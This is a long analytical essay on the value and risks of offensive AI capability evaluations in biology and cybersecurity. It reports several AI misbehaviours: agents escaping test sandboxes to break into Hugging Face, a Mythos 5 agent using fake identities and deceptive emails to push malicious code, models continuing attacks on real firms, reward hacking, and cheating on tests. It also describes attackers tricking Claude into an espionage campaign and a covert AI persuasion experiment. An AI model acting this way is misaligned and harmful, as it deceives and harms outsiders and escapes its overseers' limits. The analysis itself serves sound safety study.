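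Righetti worried that as models improve, they will pass one test after another while developers keep writing slightly harder ones. By the time a model is dangerous, it may have passed every existing test without convincing anybody that costly precautions are necessary. He proposed starting instead with a test so demanding that experts would agree in advance to act if a model passed it. In his example, beginners would try to make a fairly harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI mentors. Each would have $50,000, a space set up like a garage laboratory and perhaps three months, and would have to buy the equipment and get past suppliers' checks themselves. The trial by Hong and colleagues does part of this, but leaves out buying equipment, getting past the checks and joining the steps together.

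Even a pass on that test would have to be converted into an estimate of risk before anyone could weigh it against a model's benefits. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tries to do this for one scenario, in which a lone attacker starts an epidemic. His calculation combines the number of people with relevant training, the share who could make a virus, the share who would try, and their chances of avoiding detection and starting an epidemic. He estimates that if AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 per cent to 1.0 per cent, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

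Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower estimates, with medians of 0.1 and 0.6 per cent. But the 90 per cent range around Righetti's higher figure runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent. Better trials could reduce the uncertainty about what people can do in a laboratory, but they can't show how many people would want to start an epidemic.

### How realism brings the danger back

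Making a proxy more valid also makes it less harmless. Someone who succeeds at a good proxy has acquired most of what the harmful task requires, even if what they made is safe. A trial of Righetti's kind would leave some beginners knowing how to make a virus in a garage. Hong and colleagues limited this risk by having an advisory board of security and virology experts authorise publication, and by using unrelated materials in each task so that the steps did not add up to one working procedure. But separating the tasks in this way is also one of the main reasons we can learn so little from the trial about the whole process.

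Testing the purchase of materials would mean deceiving suppliers or making arrangements with them and the police, as EBRC planned to do in its tests of DNA companies. Righetti saw some of these problems and suggested using a defective virus that could at worst cause mild illness. He would have experts supervise and give the most sensitive steps to a trusted team working with law enforcement. These precautions are sensible, but they make the exercise less like an unsupervised attack. The final step cannot be tested at all. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, told the newspaper that "you can't test someone actually building a bioweapon".

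The laboratory trial had people carry out harmless work, but Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights had people plan harmful work that nobody would carry out (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). The 527 participants, none of them experts, wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased model. Specialists who didn't know which plans had involved the model graded them. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale. It also had to appear both among people who had the model from the start and among people who used it to revise an earlier plan.

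Only the radiological plans met that standard. An easier measure was whether the model's instruction reached expert level. On that measure, every type of weapon exceeded the threshold, with 19 to 69 per cent of the model-assisted plans qualifying, so an evaluator who used it alone would have reported alarming results for all of them. Amazon responded to the radiological finding with further safety training and stronger filters, after which the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

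The study also produced more than 350 attack plans written with the model's help, and it asked ordinary people to imagine themselves as mass murderers. Most of the plans were probably bad. But if the graders were right that some contained expert-level guidance, the collection is hazardous and someone has to guard it or destroy it. The study aimed for realism, but its graders could only guess whether a plan would succeed. Gupta and colleagues say that nobody must ever carry out such plans to check, and that the field needs better proxies.

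### Proposals for better measurement

One response is to measure how well a proxy predicts performance on other tasks instead of making it resemble the harmful task more closely. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes mapping tasks by their features and checking whether performance on one predicts performance on those near it. Researchers would use a proxy to draw conclusions about a more distant task only if it explained more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks. This is a low bar for a decision about a catastrophe. Researchers can also run the check only on tasks that are safe enough to try, so they would still have to assume that the proxy predicts performance on the dangerous one.

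The paper's advice on experiments is more immediately useful. It recommends that every study test people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Zhang and colleagues show why testing the model alone matters. Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so an attacker who simply trusted the model might have done better than the participants did. The paper also recommends trials large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. A trial that finds no significant difference shouldn't count as evidence of safety unless it can rule out an effect of that size.

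The paper proposes as its main measure the score of people with the model divided by the score of people without it, and gives a fivefold increase as an example of an effect that would matter. The ratio was 5.4 for the virology questions in the study by Zhang and colleagues. It was 0.8 for the core laboratory sequence in the trial, and even the top of the trial's interval was well below five. Since the models were mostly of the same generation, whether the result is alarming depends almost entirely on the choice of proxy. The ratio also leaves out the starting point, so a rise from 1 person in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 looks the same as a rise from 10 per cent to 50 per cent. If nobody succeeds without the model, a single success with it makes the ratio infinite.

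Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, would instead have evaluators test for fewer things. They argue that no one can check a model for every possible biological misuse, and that trying would hold back too much research. They want evaluations to concentrate on abilities that could help cause a pandemic in people, animals or plants, or other widespread environmental harm. They recommend testing for general abilities, such as changing which hosts a virus infects, rather than knowledge of listed pathogens. They also want developers to decide beforehand what result would be unacceptable and how they would respond.

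Fewer tests would mean fewer hazardous by-products, and a threshold set in advance is harder to explain away. But the abilities on the list closely match the outcomes that American policy now uses to define dangerous gain-of-function research. If an evaluator tests a biological model by asking it to design a more transmissible virus, a successful answer is a dangerous design, much as MegaSyn's output was a list of possible poisons. The evaluator would need a harmless version of this test too, perhaps asking the model to predict known results for a virus that infects only bacteria.

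### The reply from worst-case testers

Supporters of worst-case testing can agree that harmless tasks are the right ones to use but still object to how evaluators prepare the models and the people. The novices in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those with access to models never gave a model a picture of their work. A serious attacker would prepare better and might retrain the model. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk.

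Retraining can also quickly overturn a reassuring test result. Pannu and colleagues describe an academic group that trained a model on genetic sequences but left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Within a few weeks of the model's publication, other scientists had retrained it on such viruses. A test of the published version would have missed whatever ability the retraining added.

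The proxy tester can answer that an evaluator who sets only harmless tasks can still remove a model's refusals, give it good tools and recruit skilled users. OpenAI tested its retrained gpt-oss mostly in this way. Evaluators can even do some of the extra training on harmless material, such as mistakes in ordinary laboratory procedures. This answers most of the objection, because evaluators need no hazardous data to do most of what an adversary would do to a model.

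The two sides still differ over training models on hazardous material. Proxy testers would not test the effect of such training. They would instead allow a safety margin by treating a model that does very well on harmless tasks as if it were dangerous. Worst-case testers can fairly reply that a wide margin will keep some safe and useful models from the public. For pandemic risks, the margin seems the better choice, because a delayed release does less damage than a stolen model that can help start an outbreak. The margin works less well in cybersecurity, where evaluators have hardly any harmless training to use, because a model that practises on simulated networks is learning to attack real ones.

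## Whether the results are worth having

Proxy testers and worst-case testers disagree about how to measure a danger, but both assume that the measurement is worth having. It protects people only if somebody makes a better decision because of it. An offensive evaluation should therefore satisfy an inequality:

*cH* > *R*

Here *c* is the chance that the result changes a decision for the better, and *H* is the harm that change would prevent. *R* is the expected harm from the evaluation itself, including accidents during the test, theft of the altered model, and the spread of dangerous methods. *cH* is a simple version of what decision theorists call the value of information, the expected gain from deciding with better evidence.

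Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, a test would reveal the danger 60 per cent of the time, and the developer would act on such a result half the time. Then *c* is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 1.5 per cent. If acting would avert $10 billion of harm, the test's expected benefit is $150 million. If the test also carries $40 million of expected harm from theft and spread, and $10 million from accidents, its expected benefit is three times its expected harm.

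That conclusion depends heavily on whether the developer would act on the result. With the other numbers unchanged, the test is not worth its risk if the developer would act on a bad result less than a sixth of the time. If the developer would release the model whatever the result, *c* is zero and the test has no value as information, however accurate it is. The test also has no value as information if the developer has already decided to withhold the model.

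A test is also useless if everyone can predict the result. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents built by Armadin, a company that tests security with AI, beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, the Armadin co-founder's team had dismissed those benchmarks as "useless". If every new model is certain to pass a benchmark, removing a model's safeguards to run it again adds risk and produces no new information.

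Evaluation results can inform decisions other than whether to release a model. A developer might restrict who can use the model or pay for better filters, and a government might warn banks and hospitals. But if evaluators can't name any decision that would depend on the result, they can't claim that the test protects anyone.

A test can also change a decision for the worse. In the example, the test misses the danger 40 per cent of the time, so there is a 2 per cent chance that the model is dangerous and the test clears it. This error makes no difference if the developer would have released the model anyway. If the developer would otherwise have withheld it, the chance of error adds $200 million of expected harm, which the developer has to weigh against the public benefit of releasing a safe model. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss contributed to its release, so their value depends partly on how likely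 they were to reassure the company wrongly.

Evaluators should also justify each more dangerous step by what it adds to the one before. Suppose a milder test with hardly any risk would reveal the danger 50 per cent of the time. The offensive test then adds only 10 percentage points, worth $25 million, which no longer justifies $50 million of risk. Evaluators often compare an offensive test with no test at all, which overstates its value.

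Nobody knows the numbers well enough to calculate an answer. The inequality is still useful because it separates two factual disputes that people tend to treat as one: how soon adversaries would get the same ability anyway, and whether developers act on what they find.

### How soon adversaries would get there anyway

Withholding a model averts less harm if adversaries will soon have an equally capable one from elsewhere. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives a good public estimate of how soon. The institute compared two leading Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. It found that the open models trailed the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025.

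The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The higher one comes from simulated networks. A full attack on one of these has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on it as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the networks weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

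A lag of a few months makes a large difference in AI cyber capability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can complete tasks a little over half as long as the leader can, and a model seven months behind can complete tasks a little over a third as long.

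Other estimates are broadly similar. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, also matched GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks with a closed model released about four months earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag across many kinds of ability has averaged four months since January 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. The methods differ, so the longer figure doesn't show that the gap has widened.

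Averages can also hide sudden jumps. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which finds flaws in software and writes working attacks on them. AISI counted it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps it had seen, and said it could not use its estimate to predict how soon open models would match them. The Decoder reports that a joint British and American test found the Chinese model Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models at developing attacks.

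Anthropic's own researchers think others have already caught up. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", less than six months after its announcement. This is hard to reconcile with Barry's estimate, which would put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai. But even Barry's more cautious estimate leaves defenders only months to prepare.

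Adversaries can sometimes use a hosted model instead of waiting for an open one. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected that September and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers tricked Claude into trying to break into about thirty companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions.

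The attackers succeeded in only a small number of cases, and Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. The report doesn't show that the group would have failed without AI, since a state has skilled hackers of its own. But it shows that if the safeguards fail, an adversary can use a closed model without waiting for an open model to match it. The lag between open and closed models is therefore closer to an upper limit on how long a capable adversary has to wait.

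Since then, attacks with open models have become cheap. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports tests by the evaluation company Vals on two simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81 per cent of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download achieved 73 per cent. Each attempt cost two or three dollars with the DeepSeek model and 17 to 46 dollars with OpenAI's. The performance gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21.

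Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. This also gives defenders less time, since publishing a fix can expose people who haven't installed it yet.

People began to call that same month "Black October" because so many critical software flaws were disclosed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) treats it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He also thinks the strain on security teams may be a sign that the system was working, because more people were finding and patching flaws. The number of disclosures alone doesn't measure how much harm anyone suffered, because a disclosed flaw isn't an attack.

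People draw opposite conclusions from these facts. Supporters of offensive evaluations can argue that adversaries will have today's best abilities within half a year, so defenders need to know now what those abilities are. Advocates of restraint can reply that others soon copy whatever a leading laboratory builds, so an evaluator who finds a new way to make a model dangerous may have only a few months before someone else uses it.

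Neither conclusion follows from the length of the lag alone, because a short lag reduces both the benefit of a test and part of its risk. If withholding a model delays adversaries by six months, it prevents about six months of harm, and theft of the model brings the same harm forward by about six months. In the invented example, suppose access to rival models reduces both the harm prevented by withholding the model and the harm caused by theft by four-fifths. The value of the test falls from $150 million to $30 million. Its risk falls proportionally less, from $50 million to $18 million, because accidents during the test do as much damage as before. If the reduction is 95 per cent, the value falls to $7.5 million but the risk only to $12 million, and the test is no longer worthwhile.

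The harm from a theft doesn't shrink in this way if the evaluator has trained the model to do something no rival model can, because adversaries then have no substitute for it.

A short delay can also have lasting benefits if defenders use it to fix flaws, since those flaws stay fixed after attackers catch up. These estimates all concern cybersecurity. AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other capabilities, so the claim that someone will do it anyway has much less evidence in biology.

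### What developers do with the results

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the best example of a developer changing its plans because of what a model could do. The company announced in April that it would not make the model generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access for defensive work to large American technology firms and other organisations that maintain important software. Fasano and colleagues say the company wanted to give defenders a head start, and that the defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws.

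Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, tested whether that head start helped. He compared the publicly disclosed flaws of 13 firms that had access to the model with those of Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access disclosed more than twice as many flaws as they otherwise would have, and fixed them as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 per cent.

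The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell mostly because the firms disclosed more flaws. Each firm had disclosed about 29 per month, and access added about 36. On those figures, attackers exploited about 0.4 flaws per firm per month before and 0.3 afterwards, which is almost no difference. Mosk reports that the number exploited did not change. The study is good evidence that disclosing the extra flaws did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that it stopped any attacks. That benefit may appear only once attackers have similar models and find that defenders have already fixed the flaws.

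The choice of firms is also a problem, because the large companies Anthropic selected differ from the Chinese firms in many ways, including the rules they follow on disclosing flaws. According to a summary of the study that Mediafax reproduces, the increase shrinks to about 40 per cent when the comparison is with 26 large firms outside China. Mosk also can't see whether users installed the repairs.

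The study also measures the benefit of giving the model to defenders, not the benefit of keeping it from everyone else. If Anthropic had released the model to the public, the same firms could have used it, but so could attackers. Measuring how much harm the restriction prevented would require a comparison with a public release, and no such comparison exists. The case for the restriction is still strong, because defenders got most of the advantage while attackers, in theory, got none.

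The Week's *AI arms race* reports that in April Anthropic was investigating how a group of users had gained unauthorised access to the restricted model Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems. Nobody has shown that they did any harm with it. But Anthropic had strong reasons to guard the model, which it had described as too dangerous to release, so the episode is a warning to evaluators who assume that the chance of a leak is negligible.

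OpenAI made a similar decision in September 2026 about GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. It announced that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High in its Preparedness Framework, and that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI would have had less reason to divide access this way without knowing how capable the model was.

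Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks because it was concerned about the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments.

A two-week delay can prevent about two weeks of harm, unless the developer uses the time to add safeguards that last. Fasano and colleagues say that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. The evaluation changed a decision, so *c* was above zero, but *H* was probably small.

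Developers have been less willing to stop altogether. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of danger in its safety policy, and began releasing the model two days later, on terms changed because of the rating.

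Developers can defend both decisions. A company that pauses alone may lose the market to a less careful rival, and a release with strong restrictions may be safer than it sounds. But the espionage campaign shows that restrictions on a hosted model can fail. The public must also rely mainly on the developer's word that the new terms are strict enough, and the developer profits from the release.

Under Anthropic's condition about a lead, its willingness to pause depends on how far behind its rivals are. As rivals get closer, a pause prevents less harm and the developer becomes less likely to pause. Both changes make testing less valuable, even as the argument from adversaries makes it seem more urgent. If competition keeps narrowing the lead, tests that could once have justified a pause may be useful mainly for choosing filters and deciding who gets early access.

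Governments could act where developers won't. But the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks reportedly covers only certain closed models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose release nobody can reverse and for which timely results would be most valuable.

### Whether evaluation excuses capability-building

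Critics object that developers treat dangerous abilities as natural phenomena that they merely discover. Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, describes offensive capabilities as "reached deliberately", through years of data gathering and training. On this view, a company that builds a model that is good at hacking, tests it and then warns the public about it is taking credit for finding a danger it created.

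The charge affects the inequality because *H* depends on what would have happened otherwise. Restricting a dangerous model that a developer has already trained averts a great deal of harm. But compared with never training the model, the developer can't count all of this as a public benefit, because much of the harm would not have existed. An evaluation can therefore be well worth doing once the model exists and still be a poor reason for building it.

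The charge is stronger because a good test is also good training material. A hacking challenge has a goal, a safe place to practise and an automatic way to score success, all of which reinforcement learning needs. The only technical difference between testing and training is whether the developer just records the score or uses it to update the model. OpenAI used hacking challenges for both with gpt-oss.

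Developers have a scientific reason to keep their test tasks out of training, because once a model has trained on them, its score no longer measures how well it handles new problems. But they can train on similar tasks without invalidating the test, and outsiders usually can't check how similar the two sets are. A company suspected of doing this could respond by publishing how much offensive material it trained on and who had access to the test tasks.

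Some developers now openly train models for cyber skill. According to Axios, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments specifically to make it better at finding flaws. Yet noze's *GLM-5.3* quotes the company's announcement as describing "Emergent Cyber Capabilities", which suggests abilities nobody aimed for. According to the same announcement, every gain over the previous model came from further training on an unchanged base. The word "emergent" is misleading if that training included deliberate practice on cyber tasks.

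In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced another example, a model trained to find exploitable flaws and check that they are real. OpenAI offers it to approved defenders and says it stays within the scope researchers set. The training resembles the capability training in the gpt-oss study, but here the more capable attacker is the product. A company that can sell such a model has a commercial reason to build it even if no evaluation needs it.

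Developers reply that cyber skill mostly comes with general skill at programming. Mosk reports that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to find flaws, and that the ability emerged from better reasoning about code and greater independence. If this is right, a developer can't easily make a good programming assistant that is bad at hacking, and refusing to test the assistant would hide the danger without removing it.

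The reply and the charge can both be true. Anthropic may not have set out to improve hacking in particular, but it did try to make its models better at code and at working alone, and by 2026 it could foresee that this would make them better at hacking too. The evidence on whether practice improves hacking is mixed. Extra practice on hacking challenges hardly improved gpt-oss, which suggests that it was limited by its general ability, while Z.ai credits all of GLM-5.3's improvement to later training, which included cyber practice along with other material. Practice may help more once a model is capable enough to learn from it.

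Developers also say that attack skills serve defence. In its espionage report, Anthropic defended continuing to build such models by saying that the abilities attackers used also make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". It had used Claude to analyse evidence of the campaign. Project Glasswing supports this argument better than any company statement could, because independent data show large firms finding many more flaws in their own products.

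Open models can help defenders too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July, Hugging Face investigated with the open model GLM-5.2 because leading American models refused to help. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web also quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who thinks this is overstated because hospitals can't change their methods within a week, as criminal gangs can. He seems right about hospitals, which have few specialists and old software, but the firms in Project Glasswing are among the best defended in the world.

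But the defensive benefit justifies less than developers suggest. It comes from giving defenders a capable model, and the evaluation helps only if it improves the choice of who gets the model and when. Defence is a reason to build and share a model that finds flaws, but it is a reason to remove that model's safeguards and train it to be more harmful only if defenders will learn something from the harmful version that they couldn't learn from the ordinary one.

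Critics also say that frightening results help companies raise money. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in an Associated Press report carried by WTOP after the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI had always talked about how dangerous its models were, and that investors took this as a sign of how powerful they were. He pointed out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. BBC reporters quoted in The Week call the mix of fear and excitement about AI a "hallmark" of the industry's marketing.

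A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a result false. AISI independently found that Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises. No model could solve any of them a year earlier. Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, though the network had no active defenders. The alarm was more than publicity, but the motive may still influence which tests a company runs and announces, because a dramatic attack attracts more attention than a careful comparison with what people could already do.

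Companies that sell attack tools can use the same results to argue for more such tools. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, ranks models on a "Cyber Weapon Index" and concludes that the United States must create and sustain "cyber overmatch". The report also calls for stronger defences, and a government may have good reasons to want both. But if an evaluation mainly leads more people to build better attack tools, it may add to the harm it was supposed to prevent.

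## Whether tests can be kept from harming outsiders

The expected harm from an evaluation, *R*, includes harm from accidents, which can hurt people who have no connection to the evaluator. By late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI had each disclosed tests in which AI agents acted against real people or organisations that had not agreed to take part.

### AISI's test of two cyber ranges

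In July 2026, AISI compared a new cyber range with an older one by testing seven models on them in 122 runs, with internet access allowed and the developers' cyber filters off. The agents were supposed to solve a challenge inside the simulated network, but in 10 runs they took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

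Those actions were spread unevenly across the models. GPT-5.6 Sol took both of its actions in one of its 35 runs, so the other nine runs with such actions were Mythos 5's, out of 43. The remaining five models took no such actions in 44 runs, and an evaluator who had tested only those five might have concluded that the set-up was safe. But these figures are not reliable rates, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

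In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a program that anyone can download. It researched the program's maintainers and used invented identities to press one maintainer to accept the code. It also sent deceptive emails to that maintainer and another developer, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The maintainer rejected the code.

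Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had posted a warning about it. A Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026) says that more than 20 employers had turned him down for internships, and he was looking for software projects to improve his portfolio. The agent replied to his warning under a false name, saying he was wrong, then used a second false name to agree with that reply. Demir said this "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He thought he was dealing with a human hacker until AISI got in touch.

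AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm, though some of the actions had a limited effect. This is a rather narrow idea of harm, since the maintainer and the student had to deal with an attack, and the agent publicly contradicted a young man who was trying to build a reputation. AISI also acknowledges that several attempts came close to succeeding and that human vigilance stopped them. That protection depended in part on someone who was there because he needed a job.

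AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had not expected them to use it against people. Nobody was monitoring the runs live. A general security alarm detected the activity on July 28, three days after it began, and AISI stopped the runs within about an hour. In some runs, staff had also given the agent the wrong instructions, so it mistakenly believed it could not solve the challenge by permitted means. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with the right instructions.

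AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and its most important admission is that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. A connection that was harmless when agents could barely use it became dangerous without anyone changing the settings, so an evaluator's decision about how much freedom to allow needs an expiry date.

AISI also had recent reasons to reconsider before its agents began acting against outsiders on July 25. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on July 21. By July 22, AISI had reported that all five models in another study broke the rules of its cyber tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23. By July 25, it had found that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems in an earlier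 test, but it is unclear whether the company had warned AISI.

### The tests at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI did not intend its agents to reach the internet, but they escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face while trying to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords or similar credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account on another service.

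OpenAI did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until about a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It had missed earlier opportunities to stop them. About a month before a security alarm on June 27, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. Staff who responded to the alarm traced it to the agents but decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded models in training for succeeding by unintended methods, which may have taught them to look for such methods.

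After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

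In four of those runs, a model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the remaining run, an experimental model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it identified the company as real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by July 30 had not noticed anything.

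In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its original search had missed. It also reported that the model that attacked the company with the shared name had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

AI evaluators lack the accident records that biologists have, and this is the closest thing to them so far. Anthropic ran enough tests for a rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, to produce several victims, though that rate would seem negligible to someone planning a single test. The risk was also higher than average in runs where the agent had a working connection, because the total presumably includes many runs where it never had one.

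### How far each evaluator was to blame

AISI chose to allow internet access, Anthropic believed its models had none, and OpenAI tried to prevent it and failed. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* warns against treating a misconfigured environment and an escape as the same failure. This matters because a good excuse in one case may not apply in another.

An evaluator that deliberately allows internet access puts other people at risk, so it owes them a reason. AISI allowed it to make the test realistic, but the agents mainly needed the connection for downloads, and AISI already restricted network access in its other evaluations. It could probably have learned nearly as much with a restricted connection. Lipsitch and Galvani's standard for virologists was to use a safer method if one would answer the question. By that standard, the open connection wasn't justified,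 even if the test was.

On the other hand, a deliberate choice is easier to review than an oversight. Someone at AISI had judged the risk, and a rule requiring them to judge it again for each new model might have prevented the incident. Such a rule would not have helped Anthropic, because nobody there thought there was a risk.

When an evaluator exposes outsiders by mistake, how much it is to blame depends on how easily it could have discovered the mistake. Anthropic says that testing every possible route to the internet beforehand and watching the runs live would have helped. Checking the connection before ordering a model to attack seems a modest requirement, particularly because the instructions told the model to treat everything it found as fictional. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026) describes a similar OpenAI test with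 Irregular, in which GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a real website it mistook for part of the simulation.

According to SC Media, Irregular traced its customers' cases to a single fault, so they are weaker evidence of widespread carelessness than the same number of unrelated faults would be. They also suggest that one contractor's mistake can put the public at risk through several developers at once, each of which may assume that someone else has checked.

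OpenAI deserves some credit for trying to isolate its agents, and it could hardly have listed every weakness they might find. But it remained responsible for the risk after building the barrier. Once staff had seen agents on the internet without permission, an escape was no longer a remote possibility, and OpenAI chose to accept that risk by carrying on. These warnings make OpenAI's position closer to AISI's than the word "escape" suggests.

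Anthropic's view of its own case also changed. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misled about where they were. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed from what the model said. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

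The experimental model that stopped on its own also looks less reassuring, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns. The model that attacked the company with the shared name had identified the company as real but treated it as a permitted target. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearer instructions might have protected the company.

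An evaluator is still responsible for harm caused by a reckless model, just as a chemist testing an unknown substance is responsible for a leak even if the substance turns out to be corrosive. But the model's recklessness is also a problem, and it remains after the evaluator fixes the faulty connection.

### The Zurich experiment

Researchers can also wrong outsiders without breaking into anything. r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where members post opinions and invite others to argue against them. In April 2025, its moderators revealed that people who said they were from the University of Zurich had secretly used it to test AI persuasion. Over about four months, according to The Decoder, AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 of the marks members award to arguments that change their views. The bots posed as a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor, among others, according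 to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

The university said the researchers' project was about whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate, as Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post. The project also tested an ability that could be dangerous. According to iAfrica, a draft of the findings reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones and that members never raised concerns that they were talking to AI. The experiment was a more realistic test than asking paid volunteers to rate arguments in a laboratory.

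But the members had not agreed to be experimented on, and the researchers knew it. They falsely told the AI in its instructions that the members had given informed consent. Members came to the forum to change one another's minds, so they had accepted some exposure to persuasive strangers, but not to made-up accounts of trauma from a program. The forum's rules also restricted bots.

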